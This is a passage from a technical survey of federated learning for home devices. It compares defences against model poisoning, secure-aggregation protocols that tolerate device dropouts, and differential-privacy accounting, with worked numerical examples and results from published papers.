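Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification Under Siege*, designed SafeSparse for updates in which devices choose their own entries. They revised the paper in 2026. Devices send small blocks of weights rather than single entries, and the server averages each block over the devices that sent it. Let $f_p$ be the malicious share of the contributors to block $p$. If no malicious device's values for a block are more than $\epsilon$ from the honest average, then

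$$\|w - w_{\text{honest}}\|_2^2 \;\le\; \epsilon^2 \sum_p f_p^2,$$

where $w_{\text{honest}}$ is the model that the honest contributors alone would have produced. The limit depends on the attackers' share of each block, not their share of the network. With 100 blocks and a malicious share of 10% in each, the sum is 1. If the attackers instead gather on three blocks and hold five-eighths of each, the sum is already 1.17.

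SafeSparse tries to lower these shares with two tests. The first compares positions. If $M_i$ is the set of positions that device $i$ sent, the overlap between two devices is the number of positions they share divided by the number that either sent:

$$J(M_i, M_j) = \frac{|M_i \cap M_j|}{|M_i \cup M_j|}.$$

A device's score is its average overlap with all the others. The server removes devices that score below 0.6 times the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores.

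The second test compares directions. For each remaining pair of devices, the server looks only at the positions both sent, reduces the values to plus and minus signs, and computes their cosine similarity. It then searches for dense groups of at least 20% of the devices and removes them. The idea resembles FoolsGold's: attackers with the same goal agree more closely than honest devices do. (The paper's introduction describes the dense group as the honest one, but its algorithm removes such groups.)

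Jin and colleagues simulated 20 devices that all took part in every round. From round 10, eight of them were malicious. They flipped labels, sent random noise, enlarged their updates or pushed against the direction of the honest updates. When data was spread unevenly across devices and each device sent half of its update's entries, SafeSparse reached 91% to 93% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 65% to 75% on CIFAR-10, while Multi-Krum sometimes fell below 40%. The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 25.7 percentage points but does not name the dataset or attack. Small differences mean little, since two CIFAR-10 results with apparently identical settings differ by five points.

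The first test is meant to counter attacks that deliberately choose neglected positions, but none of the four attacks did this. The devices also sent 40% to 60% of their entries, so neglected entries should be rare, whereas a home with a slow uplink might send 1%.

### How the overlap test treats an unusual home

An honest home with unusual data changes different weights from its neighbours, so the positions of the entries it sends may overlap little with theirs. Such a home hardly stands out when every device sends half of its entries, because even two random selections share about a third of the positions that appear in either. It can stand out when every device sends only 1%.

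Suppose 44 typical homes each share a fifth of their positions with one another, and one unusual home shares a twentieth with each of them. Five malicious devices all send the same positions, none of which any honest home sends. The threshold works out at 0.036:

| Device | Average overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical home | 0.098 | Kept |
| Malicious device | 0.082 | Kept |
| Unusual home | 0.023 | Removed |

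The malicious devices pass because they overlap completely with each other. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds exclude honest devices but do not report how many. Raising the multiplier from 0.6 to 1 cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 53% under the attack with enlarged updates.

The second test would probably miss the attackers as well. With 50 devices, a dense group needs ten members, and there are only five attackers. Jin and colleagues' own results support this explanation. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with eight malicious devices, for different minimum group sizes:

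| Minimum group | Random noise | Enlarged updates | Push against honest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 devices | 65% | 70% | 15% |
| 4 devices (default) | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| 8 devices | 73% | 69% | 47% |
| 9 devices | 13% | 9% | 14% |

The defence failed when the minimum group size exceeded the number of attackers. Jin and colleagues did not test malicious shares below 20%, so the default minimum never exceeded the number of attackers in their tests. Lowering the minimum creates the opposite risk, that a few similar honest homes will form a group. Dropouts alone could cause this, because the default minimum is two in a round with only ten devices.

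SafeSparse also needs access to the positions each device sent. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that these positions alone can reveal private information, so this defence against poisoning would give a curious server more information to exploit.

A simpler option is for the server to choose one random set of positions each round for all devices. Five malicious devices among 50 would then supply 10% of the values at each chosen position, and Krum would compare the same weights across devices. Training would be slower, as it generally is with random sparsification.

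### Filtering layer by layer

Xu and colleagues' own method, LASA, sparsifies each update separately, but on the server. In their main tests, the server sets the smallest 30% of entries in each update to zero, then measures each layer's length and the share of its non-zero entries that are positive. If either figure is too many standard deviations from the median across devices, the server leaves that device out of the average for that layer. A home whose update has one unusual layer can therefore still contribute to the other layers.

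Removing small entries from an update helps the sign check because the signs of those entries are often close to random. An attack that slightly shifts many weights may barely change the length of an update but alter its balance of positive and negative signs.

Xu and colleagues tested LASA with 25% malicious devices. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 devices with even data and 25 per round, and for FEMNIST 1,827 devices with naturally uneven data and 100 per round. These are average accuracies across eight attacks:

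| Method | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 53.1% | 50.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 71.0% | 52.6% |
| SignGuard (filters whole updates by length and sign) | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| LASA | 88.6% | 83.9% |

Most of LASA's benefit comes from its two filters. In a test that switched its parts on and off, the filters without sparsification averaged 86.16%, and adding sparsification raised this to 86.29%. Sparsification without the filters reached only 71.4%.

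LASA saves no bandwidth as designed, because the server needs the complete updates before it sparsifies them. But an honest device could apply the same top-k rule before uploading, and the server would end up with the same numbers. Heavier sparsification did fairly little harm. With 99% of entries removed, accuracy on FEMNIST under one of the hardest attacks fell from 84% to 81%. LASA is therefore plausible for slow uplinks, and it needs no record of earlier rounds. However, neither of its filters checks which positions in the model an update changes. Attackers who concentrate their changes on neglected entries, while keeping the update's length and mix of signs normal, would probably pass both.

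### Sending only signs

With signSGD, every device votes plus or minus on every entry, and the server moves each weight in the direction of the majority. In the earlier example with five devices, the four honest devices, with values of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, outvote the attacker's −10, which would still count as one vote if it were minus one million. Since every device votes on every entry, five attackers among 50 devices always have 10% of the votes, and there are no entries with few honest votes for them to take over.

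The attackers can still tip close votes. If each of the 45 honest devices has a 70% chance of voting plus on an entry, five opposing votes reverse the result only about 1% of the time. If each honest device is about equally likely to vote plus or minus, the attackers reverse about 45% of the results that would otherwise go against them. Differences between homes make close votes more common.

Signs also discard the size of honest updates, so this method shares the median's weakness on rare classes. If 40 homes compute a slight decrease in one weight and ten homes with dogs need a large increase, the majority vote decreases the weight.

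### A test on household electricity data

*A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting* (Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) applies sign-only updates to predicting a household's electricity use, a task that suits home devices. It uses a year of half-hourly readings from 300 Australian homes, with 210 of the homes used for training.

Without an attack, the average forecast error was 9.7% both with signs and with ordinary gradient averaging. The researchers then had malicious devices alter their training data, manipulate their updates, or do both together as a colluding group:

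| Attack | Malicious devices | Gradient averaging | Signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered data | 10% | 18.2% | 10.1% |
| Altered data | 30% | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Manipulated updates | 10% | 20.1% | 9.9% |
| Manipulated updates | 30% | 42.2% | 14.1% |
| Colluding group | 30% | 34.0% | 14.0% |
| Colluding group | 40% | 39.5% | 16.4% |

Using signs clearly limited the damage, although an error of 17.3% is still nearly twice the normal level. The simulated network was much easier to defend than a real network of homes, because Husnoo and colleagues shuffled the households' data and divided it equally among ten devices, which removed most differences between homes. The seven honest devices therefore sent largely similar updates, which outnumbered those from the three malicious devices. The study compared signs only with gradient averaging under attack, so it does not show whether they work better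 than a median or a trimmed mean.

The full design also adds random noise to each sign and encrypts the result, so the server can add up the votes without reading individual ones. Encryption makes each vote much larger than one bit, which loses much of the bandwidth saving. It also brings back the original weakness, because an attacker can encrypt one million instead of one unless each device has to prove that its encrypted vote is in the allowed range.

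## Hiding individual updates when devices drop out

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, which is all federated averaging needs, while most reconstruction attacks need a single household's update. Dropouts complicate this because the masks that hide the updates cancel only when every device reports. Secure aggregation also stops most poisoning defences from working, because they need to examine updates one at a time.

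### Three devices and masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced a protocol that many later ones build on. Suppose devices A, B and C train a model with one weight, and their updates are 3, 5 and 4. All sums keep only the last two digits, so 124 becomes 24.

Each pair of devices agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, called a pair mask. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 71, and B and C on 45. In each pair, the device that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

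| Device | Update | Pair masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +20, +71 | 94 |
| B | 5 | −20, +45 | 30 |
| C | 4 | −71, −45 | 88 |

The three numbers add up to 212, and dropping the first digit leaves 12, the correct sum. Each number alone could stand for any update, since every mask is equally likely.

A real update needs a mask for every weight, so two devices must share millions of random numbers. To avoid sending them all, the devices agree on a short seed through a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which derives a shared secret from public messages. Each device then expands the seed into the same list of numbers. The server relays the messages because the devices usually can't connect to each other directly.

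### When a device vanishes

Now suppose C drops off the Wi-Fi before uploading. The numbers from A and B add up to 24, but the correct sum is 8. The extra 16 comes from C's pair masks, since 71 + 45 = 116, which is 16 modulo 100.

If the server asked A and B for the seeds they share with C, another device might drop out before answering, which would require yet another request. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this with Shamir's secret sharing. Before uploading, each device draws a random line whose height at zero is its secret key, and gives every other device a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. For a higher threshold $t$, the device uses a curve that takes $t$ points to determine. A and B send the server their points on C's line, and the server rebuilds C's key, recalculates the masks 71 and 45, and subtracts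 them.

This creates a new danger if C was only slow. Suppose its number, 88, arrives just after the server has rebuilt C's key. The server adds back 71 and 45, gets 204, and recovers C's update, 4. A malicious server could do this deliberately by declaring C missing when it is not.

Each device therefore also adds a private mask and distributes shares of its seed. If C's private mask is 33, it sends 21 instead of 88. The other devices help the server with either C's pair masks or its private mask, but never both:

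- If C is missing, they send shares of its key, so the server can remove the leftover pair masks.
- If C has reported, they send shares of its private seed. The pair masks cancel as usual.

If the server falsely declares C missing, it can turn 21 into 37, but the private mask still hides the update.

The threshold must be high enough to stop the server from collecting both secrets. With $n$ devices, $c$ of which collude with the server, each honest device releases one share about C and each colluding device releases two, for a total of $n + c$. The server needs $t$ shares of each secret, so it fails if

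$$2t > n + c.$$

With 50 devices and five colluding, $t$ must be at least 28. A malicious server could also give different devices different lists of who is missing. To prevent this, devices sign the list they received and check each other's signatures before releasing any shares. This requires a trusted register of their signing keys.

If fewer than 28 devices remained, the server could not compute the sum. Ordinary dropout leaves about 45, but an outage that left 20 would waste the round. This minimum also prevents the server from obtaining a sum over only a few homes.

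### What masking costs a home device

A home device exchanges messages with the server four times per round, or five if the protocol must withstand a malicious server, and it can drop out during any of these exchanges.

Masking increases the upload only moderately. For 1,024 devices and about a million 16-bit entries, Bonawitz and colleagues calculated 1.73 times the traffic of an unmasked update. Most of the increase comes from widening each entry to 26 bits so that it can hold the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers. With 50 devices, 22 bits per entry are enough, so a masked update for a model the size of Gboard's would take 3.9 megabytes plus keys and shares, less than the 5.6 megabytes of an ordinary 32-bit update.

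Computation is a bigger burden. Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022) found in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy* that secure aggregation took 86% to 91% of the time in a training round on cloud machines. Dropouts add work because the server must recalculate every pair mask between a missing device and a reporting one. If 20 of 50 devices drop out, it must recalculate 600 masks, each as long as the model. *LightSecAgg* (2022) avoids this by reconstructing the remaining devices' combined mask in one step, but it protects only against a curious server.

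Masking also conflicts with top-k sparsification. A device that hides its zeros has to send them, and masks cancel only if both devices use the same positions. In *Privacy-Enhanced Federated WiFi Sensing for Health Monitoring in the Internet of Things*, Lian, Zeng and colleagues describe a system that learns from how people's movements disturb Wi-Fi signals. Its server therefore chooses one set of positions for all devices, based on how the shared model last changed. Their account of the secret sharing is inconsistent. In one passage the server reconstructs only the combined update, but in another it reconstructs the devices' updates and then adds them up, which would hide nothing from it.

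### Sending one message and leaving

Pair masks force devices to wait for each other. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ten devices check in per second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes more than 15 minutes, and some of the first may drop out before the last arrive.

In Willow, a device sends one message whenever it is ready. It encrypts its update with a fresh key, using a scheme in which adding the encrypted updates gives an encryption of their sum under the sum of the keys. It also encrypts the key for a committee. The server adds up both parts from the devices that report, leaving out any that never do. The committee decrypts only the total of the keys, so its work does not grow with the size of the model.

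A dishonest device could try to exploit the addition. Suppose two honest devices have keys 7 and 12. A colluding device can compute an encryption of −19 from their encrypted keys, without knowing either key, and submit it as its own. If a fourth device reports with key 30, the four keys add up to 30, which is that device's own key, so the server can read its update. Willow therefore requires each device to prove that it knows its own key. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that these proofs need a stronger security property than Willow's analysis assumed, and closed the gap.

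*OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) also uses a committee, but the members can change every round and each sends only one message. A device masks its update with a list expanded from a seed and sends shares of the seed to the committee. Expanding the sum of two seeds gives almost exactly the sum of their lists. Each committee member therefore adds up the shares it received, and the server uses these sums to rebuild only the total seed, which it expands to get the combined mask and subtract it.

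| | Pair masks (2017) | OPA | Willow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges for an ordinary device | 4, or 5 with a malicious server | 1 | 1 |
| Committee | None | Temporary, one message each | Fixed, with setup and decryption steps |
| Dropout limit | At least $t$ devices must stay to the end | Missing plus corrupted members below one third | Enough members must stay to decrypt |
| Malicious server | Covered, with registered keys and signatures | Covered | Covered, if verifiers check the server's total |

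OPA's limit is fairly tight for a small committee of home devices. If a fifth of the devices are malicious or drop out, a random committee of 30 exceeds the limit about 6% of the time, while a committee of 100 does so less than once in 1,000 times. Willow needs a majority of its committee to be honest and not collude with the server. Bell-Clark and colleagues tested it with 100 members, but an operator could also give the committee's role to a second company.

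Willow seems better suited to slow uplinks. Its upload for 100,000 entries is less than 500 kilobytes, not much more than an unprotected 32-bit update, and takes about 4 seconds at 1 Mbit/s. In Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's example with 20,000 devices, an OPA upload for 50,000 entries is 2.36 megabytes, about 12 times the unprotected size, and takes about 19 seconds at the same speed. OPA needs no setup, though, which is an advantage if no group of devices stays online reliably.

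*DisAgg* (2026) has devices split their whole updates among a small committee, which adds them up. It was 4.6 times faster than OPA with 100,000 devices on 5G. However, each committee member must receive data from many full-length updates, which would be hard on a slow home connection.

### What the server can learn from sums

Secure aggregation hides which home sent which update, but the sum of the updates still contains information about everyone's data. With a keyboard model, for example, the server may learn that someone in the group typed "insulin" without learning who.

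If five homes each send a single-step gradient over ten pictures, the sum is the gradient of one batch of 50 pictures, apart from a scaling factor. SPEAR++ can recover batches of that size on a suitable network. The sum would not reveal which home each picture came from, but the picture itself might. A sum over 45 homes with 40 pictures each covers 1,800 pictures, far more than SPEAR++ can recover.

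The server could also work out one device's update by comparing the sums of overlapping groups. If the updates from A, B and C add up to 12, and those from A and B add up to 8, then C's update is 4. The protocol prevents this within a single run, but a device could expose its update by sending it again in a slightly different group. OPA ties each encrypted share to the current model and round, so the committee does not help twice with the same message.

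Updates normally change between rounds, which makes subtraction less exact. Suppose 50 homes take part in one round and all but one of them take part in the next. The difference between the two sums contains the missing home's update plus the changes in the other 49. If those changes are independent and of similar length, their sum is about seven times as long as a single change. The missing update could therefore stand out late in training, when updates change little. With 1,000 homes and random selection, two groups of 50 share only two or three homes on average, so this is mainly a risk in small networks.

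A server that records which homes took part also gets one equation per round. If each home's update stayed roughly the same, the server could solve for all 1,000 homes' updates after about 1,000 rounds.

### Clipping, adding noise and keeping count

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the sum, however they analyse it. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of data that differ only in whether they include one home. For every set of possible results $S$,

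$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Apart from the small allowance $\delta$, including the home makes any result at most about 11% more likely when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and at most about 403 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 6$. Jiang and colleagues describe 6 as a standard setting in this field.

The server or the devices enforce the limit in three steps:

1. Clip each update to a maximum length, so that one home can change the sum only by that much.
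2. Add random noise to every entry of the sum, in proportion to the clipping limit.
3. Add up the privacy loss over all rounds and stop when it reaches the agreed total.

The simplest accounting rule adds up the $\varepsilon$ of each round, so 50 rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give a home a total $\varepsilon$ of 5. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, call this rule overly conservative for machine learning, and more precise methods give lower totals. Clipping the whole update protects everything a home contributes. Protecting single examples instead requires computing a separate gradient for each, which can make training 200 times slower if done naively.

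This noise is a serious problem for networks with few devices. Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and the noise on each entry of the sum has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 50 devices reduces the standard deviation to 0.02 per weight, but over 1.4 million weights the noise has a length of about 24, while the average update can be no longer than 1. With 5,000 devices per round, the noise would have a length of only 0.24. Some of it averages out over many rounds, but a home network would do better with a small model. With 2,500 weights and 50 devices, the noise would be about as long as the largest possible average update.

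A trusted server can add the noise once, to the sum. If each device instead adds enough noise to protect itself without relying on anyone, the noise builds up. Capano and colleagues cite a Google system that worked this way and missed a signal common to a million users despite billions of reports. In distributed differential privacy, each device adds a small part of the noise, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the total.

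### The missing noise

Suppose the sum needs noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and each of 50 devices adds one fiftieth of it. If 20 drop out, the sum contains only

$$30 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{50} = 0.6\,\sigma^2.$$

The standard deviation falls to 77% of its intended value, so the round uses up more of the privacy budget than planned.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on two image tasks with a target of $\varepsilon = 6$. At 40% dropout, the total was 8.3 on handwritten characters and 8.2 on CIFAR-10. An increase from 6 to 8.3 makes the worst-case factor about ten times as large. When device availability followed that of 100 unreliable phones in a real trace, the total on CIFAR-10 reached 8.6.

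Simple remedies for the noise lost when devices drop out work badly. Stopping training when the privacy budget ran out cut accuracy by 19% to 29% compared with training without privacy. Planning for 50% dropout was nearly ideal for CIFAR-10 but reduced accuracy by 16% on CIFAR-100. The server could add the missing noise itself, but a curious server would already have seen the sum without it.

Jiang and colleagues' system, Dordis (Hyades in early versions of the paper), adds too much noise and then removes the excess. Each device adds enough for the worst dropout the system is meant to tolerate, in several separate pieces. For example, with four devices, a tolerance of two dropouts and a target variance of 1, each device adds pieces with variances of 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6:

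| Devices missing | Pieces the server leaves in | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 and 1/12 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| 2 | All three | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

The devices generate each piece of noise from a short seed and send the server the seeds of the pieces it should remove. They also distribute shares of the seeds beforehand, in case a device drops out before it can send its own. With 100 devices per round, this adds about 0.6 megabytes of traffic per device, whatever the size of the model. A malicious server might understate the number of dropouts so that it could remove more noise. To prevent this, each device signs the round number when it uploads, and the other devices check the signatures.

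Dordis met the target of 6 at every dropout rate up to 40%. It lengthened rounds by up to 34% when no devices dropped out and by up to 12% at 30% dropout. Accuracy was at most 0.9 percentage points lower than without the repair. That figure excludes any accuracy lost to differential privacy itself, because both versions added noise. Final accuracy was about 61% on handwritten characters and 64% to 67% on CIFAR-10, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to small, uneven datasets and the rounding that secure aggregation requires.

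Colluding devices also cause a shortfall in noise, because the server can subtract the noise it knows they added. Jiang and colleagues compensate by having honest devices add slightly more. By their formula, the extra variance is about 22% with a threshold of 28 and five colluding devices.

Correlating the noise across rounds can improve accuracy. The model is a running total of updates, so independent noise builds up, but correlated noise added in later rounds can cancel some of the earlier noise. According to *Secure Stateful Aggregation* (Ball, Bell-Clark and colleagues, 2024), ordinary secure aggregation does not suit this method because the noise has to persist while devices come and go. The paper proposes that each group of devices pass shares of a secret key to the next group, while the server stores encrypted sums. The server has to choose each group two rounds in advance, which is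 a drawback for home networks because the chosen devices may be offline by then.

### Defending a sum against poisoning

Secure aggregation can make poisoning easier. In the 50-device example, honest entries have 16 bits but the masked numbers have 22, so a malicious device can send a value 64 times the honest maximum without the server noticing. The median, Krum and trust scores are no help unless the server can somehow compare updates that it can't read. There are four main ways around this:

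| Approach | What the server can check | Extra burden on a home device |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of bounds | Whether each update is within a limit | Calculating a proof about the whole update |
| Two servers | Similarity between updates | Encrypting the update or splitting it in two |
| Group sums | How each small group affects the model | Exchanging data with other devices |
| Protected hardware | Anything, including the median | Encrypting the update and checking the hardware's identity |

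A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden update is no longer than the clipping limit without revealing anything else about it. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou describe two earlier systems that use such proofs. RoFL detects that a device has exceeded the limit, while ACORN can also identify and remove the device but needs more exchanges. In their own design, the server does most of the checking, but each device must still produce the proof, which could be slow on a cheap camera. These proofs enforce norm clipping, so they stop model replacement but not the small, repeated pushes of PoisonedFL.

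Two servers can jointly compare updates that neither can see alone. Bell-Clark and colleagues point out that both servers must then receive and process data in proportion to the total size of the updates. Sending two full-length shares would double a device's upload time to 90 seconds for a Gboard-sized model at 1 Mbit/s, though a short seed can replace one of the shares. A home-device company would also need an independent partner willing to pay for the second server.

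*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets the server see the sum of the updates from each group of three devices. The server measures how each sum changes the model's performance and gives all three devices the same score. The groups keep changing, so a device that is repeatedly in low-scoring groups is probably malicious. Zhao and colleagues identified over 95% of malicious devices and wrongly flagged at most 5% of honest ones. They assumed that the server follows the protocol but may try to infer private data, and that malicious devices attack in every round.

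If 10% of devices are malicious, an honest device in a group of three has at least one malicious partner about 19% of the time. In a group of ten, that rises to 61%, which makes honest devices much harder to tell apart from attackers. Smaller groups therefore make attackers easier to detect, but they protect privacy less, since three homes with ten pictures each make a batch of only 30.

Dropouts are also a problem for SMTFL. In each group of three, one device splits its update between the other two, and one of those passes its result to the other, which uploads the sum. If each device has a 10% chance of dropping out, about 27% of groups will lose at least one device and fail unless they can recover.

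Protected hardware places the least load on a home device, because the server can decrypt the updates inside a trusted execution environment and run any robust rule there. Jiang and colleagues warn that such hardware is still vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. The machine's owner can also manipulate which updates reach the protected area, as in the *DIST-FL* attacks described earlier.

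### Two schemes that leaked

Some two-server schemes designed to protect both privacy and the model turned out to leak updates. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found this flaw in ShieldFL. In ShieldFL, one server adds random noise to each encrypted update and the same noise to a reference. The other server then decrypts the update and measures its similarity to the reference.

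Suppose an update is 4, the reference is 1 and the noise is 70. The second server obtains 74 and 71, and subtracting them gives 3, the difference between the update and the reference. In one step of ShieldFL, the reference is the previous round's combined update, which every device receives. A single colluding device can therefore send the reference to the server, which adds 1 to 3 to recover the update. The same calculation recovers the update from every home.

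Using different noise for the update and the reference would close the leak but make the similarity wrong. Wu and colleagues instead use an encryption scheme that allows multiplication, so the first server can do this part of the comparison on encrypted updates and mask only the result. Their fix still needs a key centre to issue everyone's keys. If one server is malicious, the updates stay private, but the combined model may be wrong.

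In *DSFL*, Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) found that one colluding device could also expose every other device's update in LSFL. Each LSFL device sends its update plus noise to the first server and its update minus the same noise to the second. The second server then tells the first how far half of each number it received is from the average model. If a colluding device gives the first server the number it sent to the second, the first server can work out the average model, then the number every other device sent to the second server, and from that each device's update.

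Herath and colleagues' replacement judges devices in groups. They report 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with up to 30% malicious devices. This is surprisingly high, since plain averaging reached 84% to 90% without an attack in tests by Cao, Shejwalkar, Panda and their colleagues. The models or training settings probably differed, so the 97% is weak evidence of how well the defence works.

### What Google and Apple use

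The large deployments combine clipping, noise and, in some cases, secure aggregation. Capano and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that Google trains Gboard's next-word prediction on sums of masked, noisy updates. For its Memories feature, Apple uses secure aggregation and differential privacy to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph.

Ball and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, wrote in 2024 that Gboard also used a different design, which improved accuracy with correlated noise but relied on a trusted server to add it.

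The choice between these designs also affects poisoning, because a trusted server can clip every update itself, while secure aggregation leaves clipping to the devices.
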